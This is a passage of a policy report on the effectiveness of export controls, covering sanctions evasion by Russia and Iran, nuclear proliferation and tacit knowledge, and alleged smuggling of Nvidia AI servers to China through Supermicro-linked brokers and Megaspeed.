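*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs records through 2023 to compare changes in sanctioned trade flows, such as a particular product from Germany, with changes in flows that no government had banned. This helps to separate the effect of sanctions from the war's general disruption. Sanctioned flows fell by 55 per cent relative to the others. Russia's imports of sanctioned products from all countries fell by 27 per cent, so other routes had made up about half the loss. Most of the thousands of products studied are outside the priority list, but this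 is the most convincing estimate because it includes imports through those other routes.

### New routes and Chinese substitutes

China's share of Russia's priority imports rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Chinese factories did not necessarily make all of these goods. Egorov and colleagues examined supplies from countries friendly to Russia using Russian customs records, which list both the country of shipment and the country of origin. These countries' deliveries of sanctioned products had grown by nearly 150 per cent, almost entirely through rerouting. About two-thirds of the increase consisted of goods that originated in the sanctioning countries.

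Substitution seems to have gone further since then, at least for simpler parts. In 2021 Russia bought static converters, which change one form of electrical current into another, about equally from China and from Western countries and their partners. By 2025 China accounted for 95 per cent of the reported trade. China has not replaced the lost processor supplies in the same way. Hong Kong has taken over much of that trade, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of the chips are still Western designs. Monthly Tier 1 imports from Hong Kong hardly match what the Netherlands alone once supplied.

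Some routes closed quickly under pressure. India sent Russia $1–10 million of Tier 3.A goods in an average month of 2023 and $137 million in August 2024, but only $7 million that September. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they could face penalties for handling such trade. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a modelling study from the Bank of Finland, suggests that tighter export bans increase the incentive to evade them, while penalties on intermediaries abroad reduce it.

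Europe's experience is similar. Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* that the bans raised trade costs by only 19 per cent, far less than a properly enforced ban would. Stronger enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 then cut exports to 8 per cent of the pre-war level. According to Eunews' *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey* (2026), the study found that 36 per cent of the indirect exports went through Turkey, 23 per cent through China, 16 per cent through Hong Kong and 10 per cent through the Emirates. These figures cover only European goods, so they do not contradict China's much larger share of the total.

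### What Russia pays

By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for priority goods, a premium of about 300 per cent, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. They divided the price per item China charged Russia by the price it charged elsewhere, averaged the results by quantity, and capped extreme values. Their data end in August 2025. Russia already paid extra before the war, perhaps because it bought better or more expensive versions of the same goods, so the premium is not entirely due to sanctions.

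The same report puts Russia's premium over world prices, across all suppliers, at less than 50 per cent for most of the war. The two numbers use different benchmarks. China may sell to other customers well below the world price, so Russia can pay far more than they do without paying much above the world average. The lower number better measures what Russia loses by having to buy where it can, while the higher one shows how much bargaining power China has gained.

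Emlinger and Lefebvre compared prices for the same product from the same country across different destinations, before and after the invasion. Prices to Russia rose by 122 per cent for the priority goods. They attribute the general increase in Russia's import prices mainly to higher profit margins, since transport and insurance explained only a small part of it. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland paper based on other countries' export data, also found sharp price increases for sanctioned goods, even from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports from the same research that some increases in the value of Chinese sales came entirely from higher prices, meaning Russia spent more without receiving more of those goods.

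The evidence about quality is indirect. In 2021, goods from the sanctioning countries cost on average 78 per cent more than goods in the same categories from elsewhere. Emlinger and Lefebvre infer that Russia's new, cheaper suppliers probably sell lower-quality goods.

### Rah Roshd and an Iranian drone

In September 2022 Ukraine's air force shot down a Mohajer-6, an Iranian drone that Russia was using. The drone contained parts from several American companies, including one in Brooklyn. In April 2025 the Justice Department announced a criminal complaint against an Iranian company, Rah Roshd, its chief executive, Hossein Akbari, and its commercial manager, Reza Amidi (*Iranian Company and Two Iranian Nationals Charged*). Both men were still at large when prosecutors unsealed the complaint, and no court had tested the allegations.

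Prosecutors say that from January 2020 the two men bought American parts for Iranian drones while claiming to represent a company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Belgium. They allegedly wrote from an e-mail address that misspelled the Emirati company's name. At least three shell companies in the Emirates allegedly paid a Chinese supplier for motors through accounts at American banks.

The complaint also describes a letter in which Iran's Revolutionary Guards praised self-sufficiency and thanked Rah Roshd for designing and making servo motors, the small motors that move a drone's control surfaces. But prosecutors say both men had documents showing purchases of servo motors for delivery to Iran, including a type found in the Mohajer-6. The US Treasury sanctioned six entities and two people in Iran, the Emirates and China on the day of the charges, according to the Justice Department.

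### Trade among Russia, Iran and North Korea

Parts that Iran buys may reach Russia, and Iran has also helped Russia produce drones. In April 2024 the United States sanctioned Sahara Thunder, which it described as a front company for Iran's defence ministry. American officials said the company had helped finance a production line at Alabuga, east of Moscow, and the sale of thousands of Shaheds to Russia. According to leaked e-mails that Hayes cites, it also agreed to supply components and metals, partly in exchange for gold. Ships then carried drone components across the Caspian Sea, where Western customs officers could not inspect them.

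North Korea supplies Russia with finished missiles that contain foreign parts. CAR traced components in missiles fired at Ukraine in 2024 to a European company that had legally exported them to a Hong Kong distributor. The customers on record were wholesalers in China, one of which had taken part in trade shows with North Korea since at least 2009. At least one part dated from 2017, before the 2022 controls on Russia. A European exporter screening for Russian customers would have had no reason to stop the sale.

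Parts from a single shipment can also end up in more than one war. In 2023, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found a Japanese component in a Shahed drone in Ukraine. UN investigators had found the same model of component in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019, and the manufacturer traced both to a production batch it had sent to Hong Kong in 2017.

### Did the controls fail?

Critics can point to how many weapons Russia now builds. Hayes cites an estimate that Alabuga built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones between January and August 2024. Eunews reported that Russia had launched more than 4,600 such drones in the first seven weeks of 2026. Kuzio argues in *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* that gaps in the sanctions allowed Russia's arms industry to expand. An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief says evasion helped Russia increase missile production more than Western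 governments had expected. Militarnyi's *Researchers Identify 160 Companies Supplying Western Components to Russian Defense Industry* (2026) reports that about 10,000 Russian companies imported more than $22 billion of sanctioned goods in 2024.

Emlinger and Lefebvre reply that the restrictions should instead be judged by how much they raise costs and lower quality, because buyers can nearly always find another supplier when only some countries impose restrictions. There is good evidence of economic damage. Egorov and colleagues found that revenue at Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports fell by 14 per cent relative to other firms, and by about 20 per cent in science and technology. Firms that had done military-related procurement work also lost revenue.

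But the European Commission's stated aims included depriving Russia of critical technologies and "significantly curtailing its ability to wage war". Higher prices curtail that ability only if they leave the army with fewer or worse weapons. A government at war can afford to pay four times the usual price for a cheap chip, and can supply arms factories before other buyers. Russia has even increased its imports of machine tools since 2022, the only tier in which it has done so, although the premium it pays China for them was also near 300 per cent in 2025.

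The evidence on delay is weak too, since a new converter could get from a Chinese factory into a drone over Ukraine in about three months. Lower quality might matter more, but import prices don't measure how often weapons fail. Clearly, the controls failed to deny Russia common electronics but made many of its purchases more expensive. It is still uncertain whether Russia would have built many more weapons without the controls, because the trade studies measure imports and company revenue, not weapons production.

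## Know-how and home production

Russia may have replaced some of the foreign electronics in its missiles with its own. Once a state can make an item itself, export controls can no longer keep it from getting that item. The effectiveness of controls therefore depends partly on how hard it is to learn to make the item.

Controls can stop a state from getting a weapon it would otherwise have got, delay the weapon, or make the state spend more money and staff or accept a worse weapon, even if it finishes on time. Added expense can also cause delay, since a poor state may need years to raise the money, and a delayed programme may never finish if a war or an agreement ends it first. Ellis (2001) judged in *Beyond Nonproliferation* that the usual tools had little effect on missile exports by countries such as North Korea, though they sometimes slowed weapons development or raised its cost.

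### Kemp's argument

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that explodes, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). During the Second World War, the American bomb project considered centrifuges but dropped them because they kept breaking down, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. It relied mainly on other methods, which required enormous factories. One plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

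R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, argues that policy never caught up with the simple, working centrifuge that engineers had by the 1960s. He estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could then build a plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. American officials saw the danger early. In one government report, held in the Wilson Center's digital archive, they warned that centrifuges could bring enriched uranium within reach of 20 to 30 countries.

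The basic machine has not changed since, while most countries' engineering has improved. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states could now build it without foreign help or controlled materials. A small plant is also very hard to detect. If both claims are right, a country could enrich uranium for a bomb without ordering anything that export controls might block.

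To test this, Kemp surveyed centrifuge development in twenty countries, including some that never built a bomb, such as Italy and Sweden. (He spoke of 21 programmes in an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*.) He studied what the machine requires and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a slightly lower number, writing in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty had no outside help. Some teams were tiny. Australia's started with two people and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

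The sample supports Kemp's claim about the centrifuge better than a claim about export controls. It covers only countries that tried to build one, so it leaves out any that gave up the idea because the equipment looked too hard to get. Some of the successes were in rich industrial countries, and some programmes started before there were many controls to overcome. Australia's dates from the 1960s, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. A country with a working centrifuge also still has much to do before it has a plant with thousands of them.

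Kemp does not want to abolish controls and, according to Nextgov, accepts that they hold back better centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. Some of those routes are hard even for the richest states. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, recounts that an American company abandoned the US laser-enrichment programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. Jenkins adds that a state without foreign suppliers has to spend time finding and fixing its own mistakes. Kemp's argument is therefore mainly against expecting controls to prevent proliferation, and it allows that they can delay it and raise its cost.

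### Working on motives

If so many countries could enrich uranium, something other than technology must explain why so few have built bombs. Kemp told MIT News that most seem satisfied to have the capability in case they need it. A bomb would endanger their economic and security ties with countries like the United States. He therefore wants governments to reduce the threats that make states seek nuclear weapons, and to strengthen norms so that a leader who seeks them looks like a villain rather than a hero. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that nuclear energy programmes increase a country's technical capacity but also have political effects that discourage it from building weapons.

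Kemp concedes that this approach is harder to apply to states with few ties to the outside world, such as North Korea. Braun and Chyba, who warned of proliferation rings, want action on both supply and demand. Bell (2023) reviews research that credits American policies and US-led regimes with keeping proliferation slow. The slow pace does not settle the argument about export controls, because American policy also includes alliances that reduce other countries' need for a bomb.

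Matthew Kroenig and David Albright see the history differently. At an event hosted by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), they discussed how states, companies and illicit networks help aspiring nuclear powers, which rarely create programmes on their own. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought abroad. But this doesn't show that they had to, since a government in a hurry will buy what is for sale even if its own engineers could eventually make it. The two sides' real disagreement is over how long home production would take.

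### Why drawings and parts are often not enough

Research on tacit knowledge suggests that turning scientific knowledge into a working weapon could take a long time. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, he and Graham Spinardi, both social scientists who study technology, discuss the design of nuclear weapons. They begin with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Scientists understood most of the physics by 1943, and one leading physicist thought the rest would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plans, in 1942, provided for about forty scientists, assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, and much of their work was on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

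MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. Designers said that computer models only approximate reality, and that they themselves relied on judgement gained from experienced colleagues and nuclear tests. Some may have said this because they opposed a ban on testing, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny it. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer.

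Countries that tried to copy a bomb had to work out much of it again. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, yet it also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a different design. Pakistan reportedly needed several years to master the design it had received from China.

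Even colleagues in the same country had trouble. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, and gave its designers access to everything Los Alamos had written down. They tried unfamiliar designs and materials, and Dennis recounts that their first two tests failed, with one explosion leaving the tower that held the device standing.

Written instructions leave out what their authors do without thinking. They also describe work with particular materials and machines, so a new team using different ones has to discover which differences matter. A team that buys the equipment still needs someone who can set it up, notice when the results are wrong and find out why.

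These histories do not show how much of the delay came from missing skill. The Soviet, British and Pakistani programmes had to produce fissile material as well as design a bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. They also could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb quickly. Skills can also become unnecessary. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine.

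Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists and studied smaller efforts that failed, including one by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that written procedures are especially unreliable in this field because living organisms react to small changes in handling. Secrecy makes the work harder by separating specialists who need to solve problems together. Even within the Soviet programme, moving a production process to a new site took years and required people who had worked on it before. Much of the equipment is standard in laboratories and industry, so skill is probably a larger part of the obstacle than it is for nuclear weapons, and export licensing a smaller part.

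Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that will probably not stop a programme. This is consistent with Kemp's survey, in which small teams acquired their skill by practising at home. Dennis's conclusion also suggests that export controls do not account for all of a programme's delays, since inexperienced engineers would slow it even without controls.

### Badly managed programmes

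The political scientist Jacques Hymans starts from a trend that seems to contradict Kemp. All seven countries that tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that had tried since 1970, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about 17 years. These figures come from *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), which contains reviews of Hymans's book and his reply.

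In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans attributes the slowdown mainly to rulers who undermine the professionalism of their own scientists. A well-run programme gives its staff ample resources, lets them control their work and appeals to their national pride. A ruler with few institutional restraints is more likely to interfere. In Argentina, Juan Perón trusted an Austrian fraudster, Ronald Richter, over the country's own scientists. In China, by contrast, Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme, protected its scientists from much of the political turmoil, and they tested a bomb in 1964.

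The reviewers accepted that management matters but questioned how much. Matthew Fuhrmann objected that Hymans had not properly tested rival explanations, including export controls. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had the kind of government Hymans considers unsuitable, yet ran the second most efficient programme in history. Hymans reasonably replied that institutions create strong tendencies which exceptional people or circumstances can overcome, but this makes his theory harder to test.

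The comparison before and after 1970 cannot settle the matter either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force that year and the supplier groups followed, but the countries seeking bombs after 1970 were also mostly poorer and less industrialised than those before. Any of these changes could have slowed progress towards a bomb.

Hymans argues that badly run programmes gain much less from foreign help than well-run ones, and sometimes suffer from it. He cites statistical work by Alexander Montgomery in support. Fuhrmann, however, found that peaceful nuclear assistance encourages proliferation. If Hymans is right, denying technology to a badly run programme does it little harm. Controls would matter most for well-run programmes, but these are also the most likely to manage without imports.

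### What held back Iraq

Iraq's programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, and inspectors examined it closely after the Gulf War of 1991. It had plenty of money and many trained scientists. Foreign authorities intercepted some orders, particularly for precision electrical equipment, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that Western companies had sold Iraq much of what it needed. Iraqi engineers had to develop the rest, including the bomb itself. They drew up at least five designs but finished none of them. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, reports that the effort cost a billion dollars and that its centrifuges had accumulated no enriched uranium by 1991.

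Controls explain only a small part of this, because so much of the equipment arrived. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which may have forced the programme to turn from plutonium to the harder task of enriching uranium. Hymans considers it a myth that the raid delayed the bomb. He puts more blame on Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who took over in 1987, favoured centrifuges over the method Iraq had been developing, and intimidated the scientists with unrealistic deadlines. But Gaurav Kampani, another of the reviewers, notes that the scientists had made little progress in the six years before Kamel took over, when Saddam largely left them alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe a lack of skilled staff as the main weakness, which fits the whole period better than Kamel's interference does.

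The war and the inspections then ended the programme. Iraq did most of its buying before the Nuclear Suppliers Group listed dual-use goods in 1992, so its case shows how little bought equipment can achieve, but it doesn't show what stricter controls would have done.

Besides centrifuges, Iraq used electromagnetic separation, a slow way to enrich uranium that dates from the Manhattan Project. Dennis suggests that intelligence agencies had not expected anyone to go back to it. Export controls on the latest equipment are less useful against a government that will accept an old and inefficient method.

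### What held back Libya and Iran

Libya tried to buy almost everything from Khan's network. When it gave up its programme in 2003, it had not assembled any of the advanced centrifuges it had ordered. Kemp counts Libya as the clearest case of a state held back by its own institutions. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used the weapons complex Khan had promised, and thinks Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill.

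Export controls still left Libya dependent on an expensive and unreliable supplier, which almost certainly added cost and probably caused some delay. But the programme ended because of the seizure of the *BBC China* and the negotiations with the United States and Britain. If that counts as prevention, intelligence and diplomacy deserve most of the credit, though the delay gave them time to work.

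Iran used Khan's drawings and sample machines to develop its own centrifuge industry. It received the first of them in about 1987, but its plant at Natanz still had no operating centrifuges in 2002. Difficulty in buying parts, inexperience and uneven political support may each explain some of the delay, though published accounts do not provide a reliable way to tell how much. Sabotage of the program and an agreement to limit it both came later, so they do not explain the delay.

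After 2002 the causes overlap even more. Iran suspended enrichment for a time during talks with European governments. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, assassins killed several nuclear scientists, and a 2015 agreement limited enrichment for some years. Throughout, export controls made it harder to find good materials. Dennis, drawing on a 2011 IAEA report, writes that Iran appeared to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers.

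Kampani wrote in 2013 that Iran was still struggling with enrichment after nearly 25 years. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what power stations need, with centrifuges it had made itself. So export controls did not prevent Iran from learning to enrich uranium. The absence of an Iranian bomb does not show that the controls worked, because American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. A government's decision to stop short of a bomb can look like a technical delay from outside. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, which would have made little sense if export controls could still have stopped the programme.

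### When denial encourages home production

Refusing to sell something gives the buyer a reason to learn to make it. In 1946 an American law cut Britain off from the nuclear work it had shared during the war, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb, broke the promise and withdrew its experts in 1960. China tested a bomb four years later. Britain and China may have wanted independent weapons anyway, so these cases do not prove that denial caused them to build their own, but they do show that it failed to discourage two capable and determined states.

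North Korea has followed a similar path with fewer resources. *North Korea's nuclear and missile programs* finds that foreign technology was important but would not have been enough without heavy investment at home, from basic research to production. Researchers interviewed by MIT News describe a nuclear programme that once relied heavily on foreign technology and is becoming more independent, though they say that for some items they have evidence only of research, not of industrial production.

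Home production also costs other governments the clues they get from foreign orders and licence applications.

Some scholars therefore argue that supplying a technology can help limit its spread. *Supply to Deny*, an article on nuclear assistance, argues that research on the dangers of such help has overshadowed its benefits for non-proliferation. A country that can rely on imported fuel has less need for its own enrichment plant, and its supplier gains leverage because it can withhold the fuel. But Bell notes that cooperation can also spread knowledge and temptation. Suppliers face a hard choice between selling and refusing with any technology that a buyer might learn to make, including the AI chips that China is now trying to produce itself.

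Denying exports is most likely to backfire when the buyer has capable engineers, a large budget and plenty of time. Libya had the money but built almost nothing. Even a successful domestic industry takes engineers away from other work, and its early products are usually worse than the imports they replace.

### What would have happened without controls

To measure how long controls delayed Iran's programme, we would need to know when it would have succeeded without them, which we can't observe. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, a study of efforts to stop weapons programmes, warns that judging a policy only as a success or a failure overlooks dangerous reactions to it. For example, a government might speed up its programme after an attempt to stop it. A count of known programmes also misses any countries that controls deterred from starting one, and the court records wouldn't show them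 either.

The most useful evidence would identify a particular part, the date when a government blocked it, and how long it took to find or make a replacement, according to the programme's own records. Such records rarely become public unless a programme collapses, as Iraq's did. Even when records are available, replacing one part sooner may not have finished the bomb sooner if engineers were stuck on something else.

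The value of a delay also depends on how other governments use it. Dennis wants to slow the spread of skills so that diplomacy and economic pressure have time to work. They did work in Libya, but the United States made much less use of the years Pakistan needed to get its enrichment plant running, because it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

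## How restricted AI chips reach China, and how many

China is trying to make its own AI chips, but its developers still rely heavily on American ones. An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of calculations in parallel, which suits it to training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, known as GPUs (graphics processing units). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them, and firms such as Supermicro in California build them into servers, often eight to a machine. Of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was publicly known, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

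### Why governments treat AI chips as weapons-relevant

BIS gave mainly military reasons when it first restricted AI chips in October 2022. It argued that China could use advanced computing to design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, to run autonomous systems and to keep its population under surveillance. The rules treat the chips as items that could add significantly to another country's military potential or to nuclear proliferation, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, notes that states also have the broader aim of staying ahead in developing and obtaining the most powerful chips, for geopolitical as well as technological advantage.

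Few of these chips end up inside a weapon, unlike the voltage converters in a Shahed drone. They usually sit in a data centre, where the same server can run a chatbot one day and analyse satellite images the next. An inspector could not tell from the hardware what the server was being used for. The controls therefore depend mostly on a chip's performance and destination, and they cover Chinese hospitals and online shops as well as the army.

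### The rules since 2022

| Date | Change in American policy towards China | Main Nvidia chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires a licence for chips that exceed two thresholds, for calculating speed and for data exchange | A100, H100 |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the data-exchange threshold and adds one for performance relative to chip size | A800, H800 |
| April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence for the H20 | H20 |
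| July 2025 | The government says it will grant H20 licences | H20 |
| January 2026 | BIS starts considering licences for more powerful chips case by case | H200 |

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded, openly and legally, with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower data exchange. BIS took a year to close the gap. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly than an H100 but has plenty of memory, so it is better at running AI models than at training them.

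China imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips before the April 2025 restriction, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The restriction made smuggling more attractive. Epoch cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July. When Washington reversed the restriction in July, Beijing imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports, so legal sales did not simply resume.

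President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS published the terms in January. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, and shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must have procedures to prevent misuse. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the United States was now willing to license roughly the performance that its first rule had aimed to deny. The policy did not extend to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200. In April 2026 Epoch AI still considered the policy's effect on legal shipments uncertain.

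### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send Supermicro servers to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. The account below comes from the prosecutors and has not been tested at trial.

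The orders allegedly came from a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call only "Company-1". At the time, companies in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia could generally buy AI chips without an American licence unless they had their headquarters in China or another restricted country. A genuine order from such a company would have been legal. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. According to the Department of Justice, a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and executives of Company-1 allegedly produced false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

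The $2.5 billion often reported as the value of the smuggled goods is the approximate value of all the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that most of these servers went to China and that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many. The charges are more specific about a smaller amount, at least $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

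As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's own compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

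The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Supermicro auditors saw some of them in August 2025, after the real servers had left for China. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men doing this. The replicas could fool inspectors because counting servers and reading serial numbers reveals very little about whether the servers work.

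Glenn Anderson's idea of a point of deception fits this case unusually, because the alleged deception began inside the exporter. A senior Supermicro executive allegedly helped the buyer, Company-1, mislead the executive's own colleagues. Asking Company-1 more careful questions would have achieved little if someone at Supermicro was coaching it on the answers.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March that the men had deceived the company. Supermicro cut ties with all three, Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors began an investigation.

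### Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment. It adds a Chinese electronics executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who is also a fugitive, and connects the scheme to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Shao allegedly financed server purchases, coordinated their shipment to China, and used Shao's companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) quotes a prosecutor as saying that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military.

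*US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that one of Shao's companies allegedly develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. This is the closest link in the case between AI chips and weapons, but it is a link through ownership and does not by itself show that any of the servers helped design a missile.

The new charges also describe a front company in Japan. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Liaw thanked Shao in April 2025 for bringing in "big business", then allegedly told a broker to have the Japanese company buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed. But *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Supermicro as saying it had blocked Megaspeed as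 a customer from February 2025. If both accounts are right, orders for Megaspeed continued after the block under the Japanese company's name.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had catalogued machines equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is suspicious, but some of those chips could have been in storage or gone to buyers outside China.

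C4ADS examined who owns Megaspeed and found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Ownership matters because a company headquartered in Singapore could buy the chips freely, but the overseas branch of a Chinese company needed a licence. A seller who checks only the address on the order can easily miss the difference.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and they have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part. The attorney general said in December that there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful" and has said that it is conducting an internal investigation. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government.

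Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) reports that Huang previously said there was no evidence of diversion from nearby markets into China. At congressional hearings in early December 2026, he accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up there. His defence, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), is that Nvidia did not know, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told the company. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion in the Megaspeed case but would "get to the bottom" of the matter.

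According to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, Huang also told senators that diversion was hard to control because it probably involved a "customer's customer's customer". Makers of cheap converters and relays can say this with some justification, but it is less convincing from Nvidia in the case of Megaspeed, which reportedly bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia.

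### Smaller shipments and university contracts

Most of the known cases are much smaller. In one, the United States charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that they sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company. In another, Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

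The case of Hao Global, a company in Texas, ended in a guilty plea. Epoch AI infers from the plea deal that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. This is one of the few figures that does not depend on an untested allegation, and it is far smaller than the numbers in the Supermicro case.

C4ADS used trade records to identify 50 other small shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or an average of about $270,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Shipments of that size hardly stand out in ordinary electronics trade.

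Chinese universities and research institutes buy restricted chips too, and some of their contracts are public. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The chips were often a small item in a contract for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers not authorised by Nvidia. One buyer, a state institute called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, ordered four A100s for a communications-management platform. Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, which it said were for operating a container terminal remotely.

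C4ADS stresses that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, though the ties vary. The maritime university has supplied a design institute that belongs to a state shipbuilder and arms manufacturer, while C4ADS describes Peking University's ties to the defence industry as indirect. A 2025 contract does not prove that anyone smuggled the chips. Nvidia could legally sell the A100 to China until October 2022 and the A800 until October 2023, so a reseller may have been selling old stock. The contracts do show that a public institution in China can order restricted chips openly, since Chinese law does not forbid the sale.

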